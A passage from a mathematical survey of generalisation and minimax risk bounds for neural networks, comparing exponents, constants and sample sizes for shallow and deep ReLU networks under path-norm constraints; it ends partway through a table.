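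$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2 \le \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,\big(\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)\big).$$

The part with f averages to zero because f is fixed. The part with $\hat f$ is at most twice the best correlation that any function in the class can have with the noise. If the noise is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1, this correlation is on average no larger than the Rademacher complexity, which was at most $2v_0v_1\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$. The mean squared error at the sampled inputs is therefore at most

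$$4\,v_0v_1\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}},$$

and the exponent is 1/2, with noisy data and no smoothness beyond a limited slope.

E and colleagues proved a bound of this order for new inputs. They consider networks with m ramp-type units and a target between 0 and 1, and their estimator minimises half the mean squared residual plus λ times the network's path norm. They first show that, for all networks at once, the average loss on new data exceeds the average loss on the sample by at most about $\lambda_n = 4\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ times the sum of the path norm and one, plus a smaller term. If λ is at least $\lambda_n$, the penalised objective is therefore roughly an upper bound on the loss on new data, so minimising it keeps that loss low.

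It remains to show that some network makes the objective small. Drawing m units at random from an ideal representation of the target produces one whose squared error is at most 3γ²/m and whose path norm is at most 2γ, where γ is a norm of the target similar to the variation norm. The estimator's objective can only be lower. For noise-free data and γ of at least 1, the risk is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most of the order

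$$\frac{\gamma^2}{m} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The number of units appears only in the first term of the bound, so any width above $\sqrt n$ gives the exponent 1/2, and adding more units does not worsen the bound. E and colleagues call the bound an a priori estimate because it contains the norm of the target instead of the norm of the trained network.

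For noisy data, they cut off large losses at a level that grows with log n. They write that noise adds "at most several logarithmic terms", but these terms are not small in practice. With Gaussian-type noise of unit scale and 138,000 observations, the cut-off parameter is about 13. It multiplies the penalty term, and its square, about 165, multiplies the terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. The exponent is still 1/2, compared with 1/4 from the proof through a finite list.

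E and colleagues also use their bound to derive one for two-category classification. If we classify by whether $\hat f(x)$ exceeds 1/2, the error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most twice the average of $|\hat f-f|$, and this average is at most the square root of the risk. The square root halves the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4. For example, a risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best possible.

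The two approaches disagree because the list was longer than necessary. Sudakov's inequality, a standard result on random processes, converts a bound on how well a class can correlate with Gaussian noise into a bound on its metric entropy. It shows that the entropy of $\mathcal F_{v_0,v_1}$, measured at the sampled inputs, is at most of order $v_0^2v_1^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$. So a = 2 even for activation functions with kinks, and the balancing rule also gives 1/2. The disputed sentence in the 2018 paper is therefore true, although the paper's entropy bounds do not prove it.

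Barron and Klusowski constructed a shorter list directly for ramp networks by drawing whole paths from the inputs to the output, rather than a full set of inputs for every drawn unit. With M paths, the entropy is only about M log d and the squared error is proportional to 1/M, so again a = 2. For L layers of weights, their risk bound is of order $(L^3\log d/n)^{1/2}$, and a network with one hidden layer has L = 2.

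However, the constant in this bound contains the average variation, which also counts the weights of subnetworks and can grow with the width. Take k different hidden units, each with an outer weight of 1/k and inner weights that sum to 1. The path norm is 1 for every k, but the average variation is $(1+\sqrt k)/2$. The error is multiplied by the square of the average variation, which is about 30 for 100 units and 2,550 for 10,000 units. For a wide network, the construction therefore requires more than the limits on $v_0$ and $v_1$ that suffice for the Rademacher argument.

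### What the exponent means in observations

If we set the norm to 1 and ignore constants, the bound $(\log d/n)^\gamma$ reaches 0.01 when $n = 100^{1/\gamma}\log d$. The table gives this n for $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, along with the corresponding n for the older bound $(d/n)^{1/2}$, without its logarithmic factor.

| Bound | n for d = 1,000,000 | n for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $(\log d/n)^{1/4}$ | 1.4 billion | 690 million |
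| $(\log d/n)^{1/3}$ | 14 million | 6.9 million |
| $(\log d/n)^{2/5}$ | 1.4 million | 690,000 |
| $(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ | 140,000 | 69,000 |
| $(d/n)^{1/2}$ | 10 billion | 10 million |

The exponent affects the required sample size far more than log d does. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles the sample size in the first four rows, whereas raising the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2 divides it by 10,000. For a million inputs, only the exponent 1/2 gives a risk of 0.01 with fewer observations than inputs. For a risk of 0.1, the exponent 1/4 requires about 138,000 observations, so all four exponents are useful with n well below d.

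These differences come from the number of inner draws. At a risk of 0.01, all the lists use about 100 hidden units. The first three exponents correspond to 10,000, 100 and 10 draws per unit, and the exponent 1/2 corresponds to about 100 draws in total, or one input per unit.

The target's outer norm $v_1$ also has a large effect. The bounds with exponents 1/4 and 1/3 have the factor $v_1^4$ inside the power, the bound with exponent 2/5 has $v_1^3$, and the bound with exponent 1/2 has $v_1^2$. Doubling the norm therefore multiplies the required sample size by 16 for exponents 1/4 and 1/3, by 8 for 2/5, and by 4 for 1/2.

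The older bound already had the exponent 1/2, because the entropy of its fine net grows only logarithmically with the accuracy and the hidden units alone determine a = 2. Klusowski and Barron replaced the factor d with log d but accepted a smaller exponent, which gives a smaller bound only when d is large enough. Logarithms aside, $(1/n)^{1/4}$ is smaller than $(d/n)^{1/2}$ when d exceeds $\sqrt n$, and $(1/n)^{1/3}$ is smaller when d exceeds $n^{1/3}$. With a million observations, the crossover points are 1,000 and 100 inputs. In the right-hand column of the table, the older bound is therefore smaller than the bound with exponent 1/4 but larger than the one with exponent 1/3. A bound with log d and the exponent 1/2 improves on the older one at practically every dimension.

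All these bounds require more observations once their constants are included. With a million input variables, the inequality for the error at the sampled inputs, which has a factor of $4\sqrt2$, takes 4.6 million observations to reach 0.01, about 34 times the figure in the table. The proof by E and colleagues includes a term equal to $8\lambda_n$ when γ = 1, and reducing that term alone to 0.01 takes about 300 million observations.

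### Data without noise

If the data contain no noise and the target belongs to the class, the exponent can be close to 1. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) proved this in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* for any class whose Rademacher complexity is known. The usual argument multiplies the complexity by the largest slope of the loss, which gives $1/\sqrt n$. But the slope of the squared loss $(t-y)^2$ with respect to the prediction $t$ has magnitude $2|t-y|$, twice the square root of the loss, so it is far below its largest value when the prediction is nearly right.

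Srebro and colleagues explain the gain with a heuristic calculation. Let $\mathcal R$ be the Rademacher complexity, $L$ the expected loss of the fitted function and $L^*$ the smallest expected loss in the class. Using the slope near the fitted function in place of the largest slope gives $L \le L^* + c\sqrt{L}\,\mathcal R$ for some constant c. If $L^* = 0$, we can divide by $\sqrt L$ and find that $L$ is at most $c^2\mathcal R^2$. The rigorous version has the form

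$$L - L^* \le C\Big(\sqrt{L^*}\,(\log n)^{3/2}\,\mathcal R + (\log n)^3\,\mathcal R^2\Big),$$

apart from terms that don't involve the complexity. For ridge combinations $\mathcal R^2$ is of the order $v_0^2v_1^2\log d/n$, so noise-free data give the exponent 1 up to powers of log n. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses the theorem for this reason, noting that the usual $1/\sqrt n$ is tight for some losses but often loose for squared error.

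But the powers of log n delay the benefit until the sample is very large. With norm 1 and a million inputs, $\log d/n$ reaches 0.01 at about 1,400 observations. Multiplying by $(\log n)^3$ raises this to about 5.1 million, while the exponent 1/2 without extra logarithms requires about 140,000. The bound with $(\log n)^3$ and the bound with exponent 1/2 require the same number of observations only at a target risk of about 0.0001. The theorem also has a constant, which Srebro and colleagues bound only by $10^5$. They prove bounds without the logarithms for problems that are convex in the weights, but fitting the inner weights of a network is not convex.

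With noise, $L^*$ equals the noise variance, and the term with $\sqrt{L^*}$ brings the exponent back to 1/2. Srebro and colleagues show that this slower rate is unavoidable for linear functions with a bounded Euclidean norm. A version of their example has noise variance 1, n = 10,000 observations and 100 possible inputs, each with a true value of 0.05 or −0.05. Each input occurs about 100 times, so the average output at an input has a standard error of 0.1, twice the size of the true value. No estimator can then do much better than always answering zero, which has risk 0.0025, a quarter of $1/\sqrt n$. The number of possible inputs in this example grows as $\sqrt n$, so more observations don't remove the difficulty. If the number of inputs stayed fixed, the risk would eventually fall as 1/n even with noise.

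In the noise-free part of their analysis, E and colleagues estimated exponents numerically for a target that is a single ramp unit. Networks with one hidden layer had exponents of 1.18, 1.23 and 1.02 with 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs. Kernel ridge regression, which in effect fixes the distribution of the inner weights beforehand and fits only the outer ones, had exponents of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14 at the same dimensions. The network's exponents are near 1, the value in the noise-free theory, and do not decline steadily with dimension. But a single unit is the simplest target in the class, and the exponent 1/2 has to hold for every target with the same norm.

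## How close are the proved rates to the best possible?

The exponent 1/2 comes from analysing particular estimators, so another estimator might do better. Only a lower bound on the minimax risk can rule this out. Klusowski and Barron proved such a bound in 2017 for ridge combinations of sines. They constructed a large packing whose members are so close to zero that n noisy observations are rarely enough to identify the true function.

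### A packing made of sines

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the cube, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the activation function is $\phi(z)=\sqrt2\sin(\pi z)$. The building blocks are hidden units φ(θ·x) whose inner weights are whole numbers with absolute sum at most $v_0$. These units are orthonormal, which means that each has mean square 1 and the product of two different units averages to zero. To see why, write the product as

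$$2\sin(\pi\theta\cdot x)\,\sin(\pi\theta'\cdot x)=\cos\big(\pi(\theta-\theta')\cdot x\big)-\cos\big(\pi(\theta+\theta')\cdot x\big).$$

For any nonzero integer vector w, cos(πw·x) runs through complete periods along at least one coordinate, so it averages to zero over the cube. Different units are orthogonal unless their vectors are θ and −θ, in which case the units are negatives of each other. We can avoid such pairs by using only vectors without negative entries. Excluding the zero vector, there are $M=\binom{d+v_0}{v_0}-1$ of these. With a million inputs, M is a million for $v_0=1$ (one unit per input) and about 500 billion for $v_0=2$.

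Now choose a set S of L units and give each the outer weight $v_1/L$:

$$f_S(x)=\frac{v_1}{L}\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt2\,\sin(\pi\theta_k\cdot x).$$

The outer weights sum to $v_1$, so $f_S$ belongs to the class. Because the units are orthonormal, its mean square is $v_1^2/L$. If D units belong to exactly one of two sets, the squared distance between the two functions is $v_1^2D/L^2$.

A packing therefore needs many sets of L units that overlap little. Such a collection is called a constant-weight code in coding theory. By a known lemma, if L is at most M/10, there are at least $\binom{M}{L}^{1/2}$ sets with D at least L/5 for every pair. The squared distance between any two of the corresponding functions is then at least $v_1^2/(5L)$.

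With a million inputs, $L=100$ and $v_0=v_1=1$, the packing has at least $10^{221}$ members. Each function in it has mean square 0.01, and the squared distance between any two is at least 0.002.

The last step uses Fano's inequality. Draw the true function at random from a packing with N members. Any rule that guesses it from the data is then wrong with probability at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log N},$$

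where I is the mutual information, the average amount of information that the data carry about the function. Each observation contributes at most half the mean square of the functions, so I is at most $nv_1^2/(2L)$. In the example, log N is about 509 and I is at most n/200. With 50,000 observations, I is at most 250, and every rule is wrong more than half the time.

For any estimator, we can guess the truth by choosing the packing member closest to the estimate. When the guess is wrong, the estimate is at least half the spacing away from the truth, so its squared error is at least a quarter of 0.002, or 0.0005. The average risk over the packing is therefore at least 0.00025, and at least one member has a risk that large.

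For larger samples, we choose a larger L, which makes the functions smaller and the packing bigger. As long as L is at most $\sqrt M$, log N is at least (L/4) log M. The mutual information is then at most half of log N if we take $L=2v_1(n/\log M)^{1/2}$, and the risk is at least about $(v_1/80)(\log M/n)^{1/2}$. Since log M is of order at least $v_0\log(1+d/v_0)$ when d exceeds $v_0$, this gives Klusowski and Barron's theorem:

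$$R_{n,d}\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{v_0v_1^2\log(1+d/v_0)}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The hardest targets in this argument have on the order of $\sqrt n$ equally important units. A target with a few large units is easier to estimate, because each unit stands out more clearly from the noise.

### How large must the dimension be?

The condition $L \le \sqrt M$ requires $M \log M \ge 4v_1^2n$, so there must be roughly as many available units as observations. The number of inputs needed to supply these units depends strongly on $v_0$. With a million observations and $v_1=1$, $d$ must be about 316,000 if $v_0=1$, because each input then supplies only one unit. If $v_0=2$, about 800 inputs are enough, since units can combine two inputs. About 120 inputs are enough for $v_0=3$ and about 30 for $v_0=5$.

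If $v_0$ is larger than d, counting the whole-number vectors gives a different lower bound:

$$R_{n,d}\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{d\,v_1^2\log(1+v_0/d)}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

This bound requires $(1+v_0/d)^d$ to be large enough relative to $n$, which holds once $d$ is large compared with $\log n$. It shows that no estimator can avoid the factor $d$ in the classical bounds if the inner weights may be very large. The dimension can enter through its logarithm only because $v_0$ is small compared with $d$.

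### Sigmoids, clipped units and polynomials

The lower bound extends to sigmoid-type units because a sine on a bounded interval is a weighted sum of steps. On $[-v_0, v_0]$, the total weight of these steps is proportional to $v_0$, so the class of sine combinations lies within a class of step networks with inner norm bound 1 and outer norm bound of order $v_0v_1$. It also lies within a class of clipped linear networks with inner norm bound 2 and outer norm bound of order $v_0^2v_1$. A larger class cannot have a smaller minimax risk, so the lower bound holds for both network classes.

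For clipped units with a fixed outer norm bound $V$, we can choose which sines to use. With $v_0=1$, the lower bound is of order $V(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ but requires many inputs. A larger $v_0$ requires far fewer inputs but reduces the bound by a factor of $v_0^{3/2}$. For 30 inputs and a million observations, $v_0=5$ reduces the bound by a factor of 11.

Klusowski and Barron also considered units that apply a Hermite polynomial (a polynomial from a family that is orthogonal under the normal distribution) to θ·x, with independent standard normal inputs. Here they use constant-weight codes twice. The first code selects the inner weights. Each θ has $v_0^2$ entries equal to $1/v_0$ and zeros elsewhere, so its absolute sum is $v_0$ and its Euclidean length is 1. Any two of these vectors share at most nine tenths of their inputs. The correlation between two units with polynomials of degree ℓ is $(\theta\cdot\theta')^\ell$,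 hence at most $0.9^\ell$, and a high degree makes the units almost orthogonal. With L = 100, for example, degree 57 is enough. The second code selects sets of units as before, and the lower bound becomes

$$c\left(\frac{v_0^2v_1^2\log(d/v_0^2)}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

This has the same powers of $v_0$ and $v_1$ as the Rademacher upper bound, because each unit now selects $v_0^2$ inputs, whereas a sine unit selects at most $v_0$. But the upper bound assumes that the activation function has a bounded slope, and a polynomial's slope is unbounded. The result therefore suggests that the factor $v_0^2$ may be necessary for some activation functions, but it doesn't prove this for those the upper bound covers.

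### Linear functions are already this hard

When $v_0=1$, every sine unit in the packing depends on a single input. The packing then consists of linear combinations of the d transformed inputs $\sqrt2\sin(\pi x_j)$, and the proof uses only their orthonormality. If the inputs are independent random signs, the coordinates $x_j$ are orthonormal too. The same proof therefore gives a lower bound for linear functions β·x whose absolute weights sum to at most V:

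$$\frac{V}{80}\left(\frac{\log d}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*, showed that this order is the best possible for linear regression by proving upper and lower bounds of order $V\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ on the error at the sampled inputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The lower bound assumes that the inputs are not too strongly correlated and that $d/(V\sqrt n)$ is at least of the order of some positive power of d. For fixed V, d must therefore exceed $\sqrt n$ by a factor of order some positive power of n, but it may be smaller than n. We can relax the condition in the sine proof in the same way by allowing L to be closer to M, though this makes the constant smaller.

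Some condition on d is unavoidable for linear functions, because ordinary least squares can have a smaller error than $(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ when d is small relative to n. With 100 inputs, a million observations and a noise variance of 1, least squares has an error of about d/n = 0.0001 at the sampled inputs. The formula gives 0.0021, about twenty times as much.

ReLU networks inherit the lower bound because two units can represent any linear function exactly:

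$$\theta\cdot x=\max(\theta\cdot x,0)-\max(-\theta\cdot x,0).$$

The path norm of this pair is twice the absolute sum of θ. The class of ReLU networks with path norm at most V therefore contains all linear functions with absolute sum at most V/2, so its minimax risk is at least as large as theirs.

The known upper bound for networks has the same order, so replacing the linear functions by the much larger network class raises the worst-case risk by at most a constant factor. Klusowski and Barron note the resemblance to linear regression and stress how much richer their class is. Both methods have the same dependence on log d and n, so this dependence cannot explain any advantage a network has over sparse linear regression on data with d > n. The network has an advantage only when the target is far from linear and still has a small norm as a network.

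Linear regression can have a faster rate than $(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ if few inputs matter. Raskutti and colleagues found that when at most $s$ weights are non-zero, the minimax error is of order $\sigma^2s\log(d/s)/n$, so the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2. For a million inputs, 100,000 observations, $s = 10$ and unit noise, this formula gives 0.0012, compared with 0.012 for the slower rate.

### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

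When Klusowski and Barron published their lower bound, with exponent 1/2, their upper bounds had exponents of 1/4 and 1/3. They asked whether the exponent in the lower bound could be reduced toward those values, which would have meant the problem was harder than their lower bound showed.

The upper bounds closed the gap instead. The bound of E and colleagues already had the exponent 1/2, and Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, proved a simpler one with explicit constants. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it is

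$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f\|^2\le 2V(\sigma+4B)\left(\frac{2\,(2\log2+\log(2d))}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here V limits the path norm of the target and B limits its absolute value. The inputs may have any distribution on the cube, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The rate has the same order for other noise with similarly thin tails. The estimator must minimise the squared error exactly over all networks that satisfy both limits.

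The result also improves the rate for functions with a bounded spectral norm. In 2018, Barron and Klusowski had proved only the exponent 1/3 for these functions, using a norm that weights each frequency by its square. Such a function minus its linear approximation at the origin is a limit of ReLU networks with path norm at most twice the function's spectral norm, so the 2019 theorem gives the exponent 1/2.

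The upper and lower bounds now agree in their dependence on $n$ and $d$, giving a minimax risk of order $(\log d/n)^{1/2}$, under the following assumptions. The target is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, or a limit of such networks, with path norm at most $V$ and values bounded by $B$, where $V$ and $B$ are fixed and $B \ge V/2$. The noise is Gaussian with a fixed positive variance. The inputs lie in the cube and have independent coordinates, such as uniform variables or random signs. The dimension satisfies $d \ge n^{1/2+\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, and $\log d$ is small compared with $n$.

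### What remains loose

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With a million inputs, a million observations and V = B = σ = 1, the upper bound is 0.056. The linear functions in the class give a lower bound of 0.000023, which is about 2,400 times smaller. Both proofs use crude inequalities, so the true minimax risk could be anywhere in between.

The dependence on the norms is only partly settled. The table compares the best upper and lower bounds discussed so far, leaving out constant factors.

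| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, error at the sampled inputs | $V\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ | $V\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ |
| ReLU, error at new inputs | $V(\sigma+B)(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ | $V\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ |
| Sine units, error at the sampled inputs | $v_0v_1\sigma(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ | $v_0^{1/2}v_1\sigma(\log(1+d/v_0)/n)^{1/2}$ |
| ReLU, no noise, d > n | $V^2(\log n)^3\log d/n$ | $V^2/n$ |

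For ReLU networks, only the product of the inner and outer norms matters, because multiplying a unit's inner weights by a positive number and dividing its outer weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. At the sampled inputs, the upper and lower bounds then match even in their dependence on V and σ. At new inputs, the upper bound has an additional term B. If the target takes values as large as V, this upper bound grows as V², while the lower bound grows as V. Barron and Klusowski call the one-hidden-layer bounds essentially optimal based on a lower bound that grows only as the fourth root of the norm. The comparison with linear functions gives a stronger lower bound, which grows in proportion to the norm.

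Sine units don't have this freedom to rescale, so $v_0$ matters separately. For $v_0=100$, the factor $\sqrt{v_0}$ between the two bounds is 10.

Without noise, the argument based on Fano's inequality fails, because exact observations can carry unlimited information. But when d exceeds n, even exact data do not determine a linear function. For any n inputs, some non-zero weight vector β on the first n + 1 coordinates gives β·x = 0 at all n inputs, because n equations cannot determine n + 1 unknowns. We can scale β so that its absolute weights sum to V. The functions β·x and −β·x then produce identical data, so any estimate is at least half their distance from one of them. If the coordinates of a new input are uncorrelated with variance 1, the squared error for that function is at least the sum of the squared weights, which is at least V²/(n+1). The noise-free exponent of 1 is therefore the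 best possible when d > n, and only logarithmic factors remain open.

### Better exponents in fixed dimension

If d stays fixed while n grows, the exponent can exceed 1/2. Parhi and Nowak (2021, *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*) studied functions on the unit ball that combine ReLU units with limited total weight, measuring the inner weights by Euclidean length. They showed the minimax risk is of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ up to logarithmic factors. A wide network trained with weight decay (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) attains this rate if training finds a global minimum.

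*Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) uses the path norm on the cube and proves the slightly smaller exponent (d+2)/(2d+2), with an explicit factor of d² in the bound. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (Ma and Yang, 2026) considers functions whose spectral norm weights each frequency by roughly its s-th power, so a larger s means a smoother function. The minimax exponent for this class is (d+2s)/(2d+2s), again up to logarithmic factors.

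The last column of the table shows how much smaller $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ is than $n^{-1/2}$ with a million observations.

| Inputs d | Parhi and Nowak | Liu and colleagues | Ma and Yang, s = 2 | Gain over exponent 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | – | 0.833 | 63 times |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.583 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 1.11 times |
| 1,000 | 0.5007 | 0.5005 | 0.5010 | 1.01 times |

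In general, the gain is $n^{3/(4d+6)}$, which is less than 2.2 whenever $d$ is at least $\log n$. For a million observations, $\log n$ is about 14, so the better exponent makes a substantial difference only for problems with a few inputs.

The constants and logarithms in these bounds can easily outweigh such a gain. Parhi and Nowak describe their rate as immune to the curse of dimensionality because the exponent tends to 1/2 as $d$ grows, but they don't specify how their constants depend on $d$. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant growing exponentially with $d$ would reintroduce the curse. With 100 inputs, even a factor of $1.1^d$ would multiply the bound by about 14,000.

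Parhi and Nowak's class also puts no limit on the linear part of the function. With unit noise, fitting an unrestricted linear function adds about d/n to the risk at the sampled inputs. When n is close to d, this is close to 1 but $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so a bound that covers such samples needs a constant of order at least $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithms. When d exceeds n, the data do not determine the linear part in some directions, and the worst-case risk at new inputs is unbounded. The fixed-dimension theorem therefore cannot replace the logarithmic bound when d > n.

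With 10 inputs and all other constants set to 1, the bound of Liu and colleagues, $d^2n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$, is smaller than $(\log d/n)^{1/2}$ only when n exceeds about $10^{40}$. They describe their bound on the metric entropy, $6144\,d^5\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+2)}$, as an improvement on the one of order $\log d/\varepsilon^2$. For 10 inputs, their bound is smaller only when the distance ε is below about $5\times10^{-26}$, if the second bound has a constant of 1.

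A logarithmic factor also weakens Ma and Yang's upper bound. For 100 inputs and s = 1, the factor is about $(\log n)^{3.5}$, which is about 10,000 for a million observations. The better exponent reduces the bound by only 7 percent.

Assuming more smoothness also cannot raise the exponent above 1/2 once d is large enough for the sine packing with $v_0=1$. Each sine in that packing varies along one coordinate, with frequency π, so weighting frequencies by their s-th power gives every packing member the spectral norm $\sqrt2\,\pi^sv_1$, regardless of d. The lower bound with exponent 1/2 therefore holds for every s, although its constant shrinks as s grows.

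In fixed dimension, however, networks have a clear advantage over kernel methods. Parhi and Nowak proved that any estimator that is linear in the outputs, such as kernel ridge regression, has a worst-case risk of order at least $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ on their class. With 10 inputs and a million observations, this lower bound is 0.041 and the minimax rate is 0.0004, if we set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms. The exponent 3/(d+3) tends to zero as d grows. The bound does not apply to sparse linear regression with an absolute-weight penalty, because its fit is a non-linear function of the outputs.

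Bounds that depend explicitly on both $d$ and $n$ are much less sharp. Klusowski and Barron quote a lower bound for fixed dimension proportional to $(d^4n)^{-1/2-1/(d+2)}$ and an upper bound proportional to $(d/n)^{1/2+1/(2(d+1))}$. With 100 inputs, a million observations and all norms and constants equal to 1, the lower bound is $7\times10^{-8}$ and the upper bound is 0.0096.

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) gives explicit upper and lower bounds that are closer together, but they depend on width and depth instead of d. For networks with L layers of width w and a norm of at most R, the minimax risk lies between constant multiples of $Lw^2R^2/n$ and $L^2w^2R^2\log(Lwn)/n$ when the noise variance is of order R². Both bounds decrease as 1/n, up to a logarithm, but $Lw^2$ is roughly the parameter count, and the theorem requires n to be at least $L^2w^2\log(Lw)$.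 For two layers of width 512, that is about 7.3 million observations, so the result does not apply to overparameterised networks.

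## Does depth change the rate?

With a fixed path norm, extra layers leave the rate exponent at 1/2 and the dependence on d logarithmic. Depth changes only the factor multiplying the rate. In the earliest published bounds this factor doubles with every layer, while in the best one it hardly grows. Much of this difference comes from how each bound measures the network's weights.

### Moving weights along paths

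Let L again be the number of layers of weights, which is 2 for a network with one hidden layer. In a ReLU network of any depth, we can still divide all the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and multiply all the weights leaving it by the same number without changing the function.

Take a small network with two hidden layers:

$$h_1=\max(4x_1,0),\qquad h_2=\max(0.5x_2,0),\qquad f=\max(0.5h_1-2h_2,\,0).$$

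Dividing the weight 4 by 4 turns the weight on $h_1$ from 0.5 into 2. Dividing the weight 0.5 by 0.5 turns the weight on $h_2$ from −2 into −1. The last unit now has incoming weights 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3. Dividing them by 3 leaves a factor of 3 at the output, which we can move back through all the layers to the inputs:

$$f(x)=\max\Big(\tfrac23\max(3x_1,0)-\tfrac13\max(3x_2,0),\;0\Big).$$

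The number 3 is the path norm. The path from $x_1$ contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the path from $x_2$ contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets Using Total Path Variation*, proved that we can rewrite every deep ReLU network in the same way, so that the absolute weights entering each unit sum to 1 and every input is multiplied by the path norm V.

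Other bounds compute a norm for each layer and multiply the results. If the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units, the original form of the example gives 4 × 2.5 = 10. This product is never smaller than the path norm, and rescaling the units changes the product but not the path norm.

### Drawing whole paths

Barron and Klusowski (2018) draw M paths with probabilities proportional to the absolute path weights, and build a sparse network from how often the paths pass from one unit to the next. Each path consists of one input and one unit from every hidden layer, so if each layer has about d units, the description length of a path is about L log d. The entropy of the M paths is then about ML log d.

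To bound the error, they replace the original weights with sampled ones, one layer at a time. Adding up the errors of the L replacements gives a squared error of at most $L^2\,\bar V^2\,V/M$, where

$$\bar V=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{V_\ell^{\rm in}+V_\ell^{\rm out}}2$$

is the average variation. For the units in layer ℓ, counted from the output, $V_\ell^{\rm in}$ is the total weight of all paths from the inputs to these units, and $V_\ell^{\rm out}$ is the total weight of all paths from them to the output. Barron and Klusowski call $\bar V\sqrt V$ the composite variation.

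For a squared error of ε², M must be of order $L^2\bar V^2V/\varepsilon^2$, and the balancing rule gives

$$R_n\le C\,L\,\bar V\sqrt V\left(\frac{(L-2)\log\bar d+\log(8e\,d)}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is a geometric mean of the hidden widths, and $C$ depends on the noise and on the largest value of the target. If the widths are similar to $d$, the bound is of order $(L^3\log d/n)^{1/2}$, as stated in the paper's abstract. A second version replaces $\log\bar d$ with the logarithm of $\bar V\sqrt{Vn}$ and so holds for any width.

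The composite variation is at least V and can be much larger. In a network with ten layers of weights, 10,000 equally important units in each hidden layer and V = 1, it is about 90 even with the best scaling of the units. The excess arises because the ramp's kink biases the sampled units, so the errors of different units need not cancel. Barron and Klusowski left open whether a better sampling method could remove this bias.

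### Keeping the factor of 2 inside a logarithm

Their 2019 paper avoids the problem by bounding the Rademacher complexity instead. With one hidden layer, removing the activation function doubled the bound. In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro repeated this step for every layer, which gave a bound proportional to $2^L$.

Golowich and colleagues found a way to prevent the factors from multiplying. They apply an exponential function before taking the average over the random signs and a logarithm afterwards, which can only increase the result. Each layer still doubles the average, but the logarithm turns $2^L$ into L log 2. At the inputs, only 2d signed sums remain, each multiplied by V. For any positive λ, this gives

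$$n\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{L\log2+\log(2d)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda V^2n}{2}.$$

A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second. The best choice gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le V\left(\frac{2\,(L\log2+\log(2d))}{n}\right)^{1/2}.$$

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a target bounded by B, Barron and Klusowski multiply this by 2(σ + 4B) to obtain a risk bound of order $V((L+\log d)/n)^{1/2}$. This improves on the 2018 result because the path norm replaces the composite variation, which removes the hidden widths, and because depth is added to log d instead of multiplying it.

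With a million inputs and V = B = σ = 1, a risk of 0.1 requires about 318,000 examples for L = 2 and 2.4 million for L = 152, the depth of a well-known image network. The sample size grows by a factor of 7.5. Under the $L^3\log d$ bound, it would grow by a factor of about 440,000.

Golowich and colleagues had already proved a bound with $\sqrt{L+\log d}$, but multiplied by a product over the layers, in which each layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. If we rescale the network so that the absolute weights entering each unit sum to 1, with a factor of $V$ left at the output, this product equals $V$. The 2019 paper therefore adds the rescaling, which does not change the function the network computes.

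The estimator in the theorem requires V to be known in advance. Barron and Klusowski also describe a penalised version, which minimises the mean squared residual plus a penalty of order $((L+\log d)/n)^{1/2}$ times the path norm. Its risk is at most about the smallest possible sum of squared approximation error and penalty, so the target need not be a network. But computing this estimator requires searching a finite list of networks that covers the whole class, which is no easier than the discretised search for one hidden layer.

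### What the depth-free bound costs

Golowich and colleagues also studied networks whose layers have bounded Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For inputs of Euclidean length at most 1, the complexity is at most of the order of the product of these norms times $\sqrt{L/n}$. The earlier bound had $2^L/\sqrt n$ in place of $\sqrt{L/n}$.

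The table shows how much the depth factor in each bound grows compared with L = 2. The factors multiply different norms, so the table compares only their growth. The last row assumes a million inputs.

| Bound | Depth factor | L = 10 | L = 22 | L = 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
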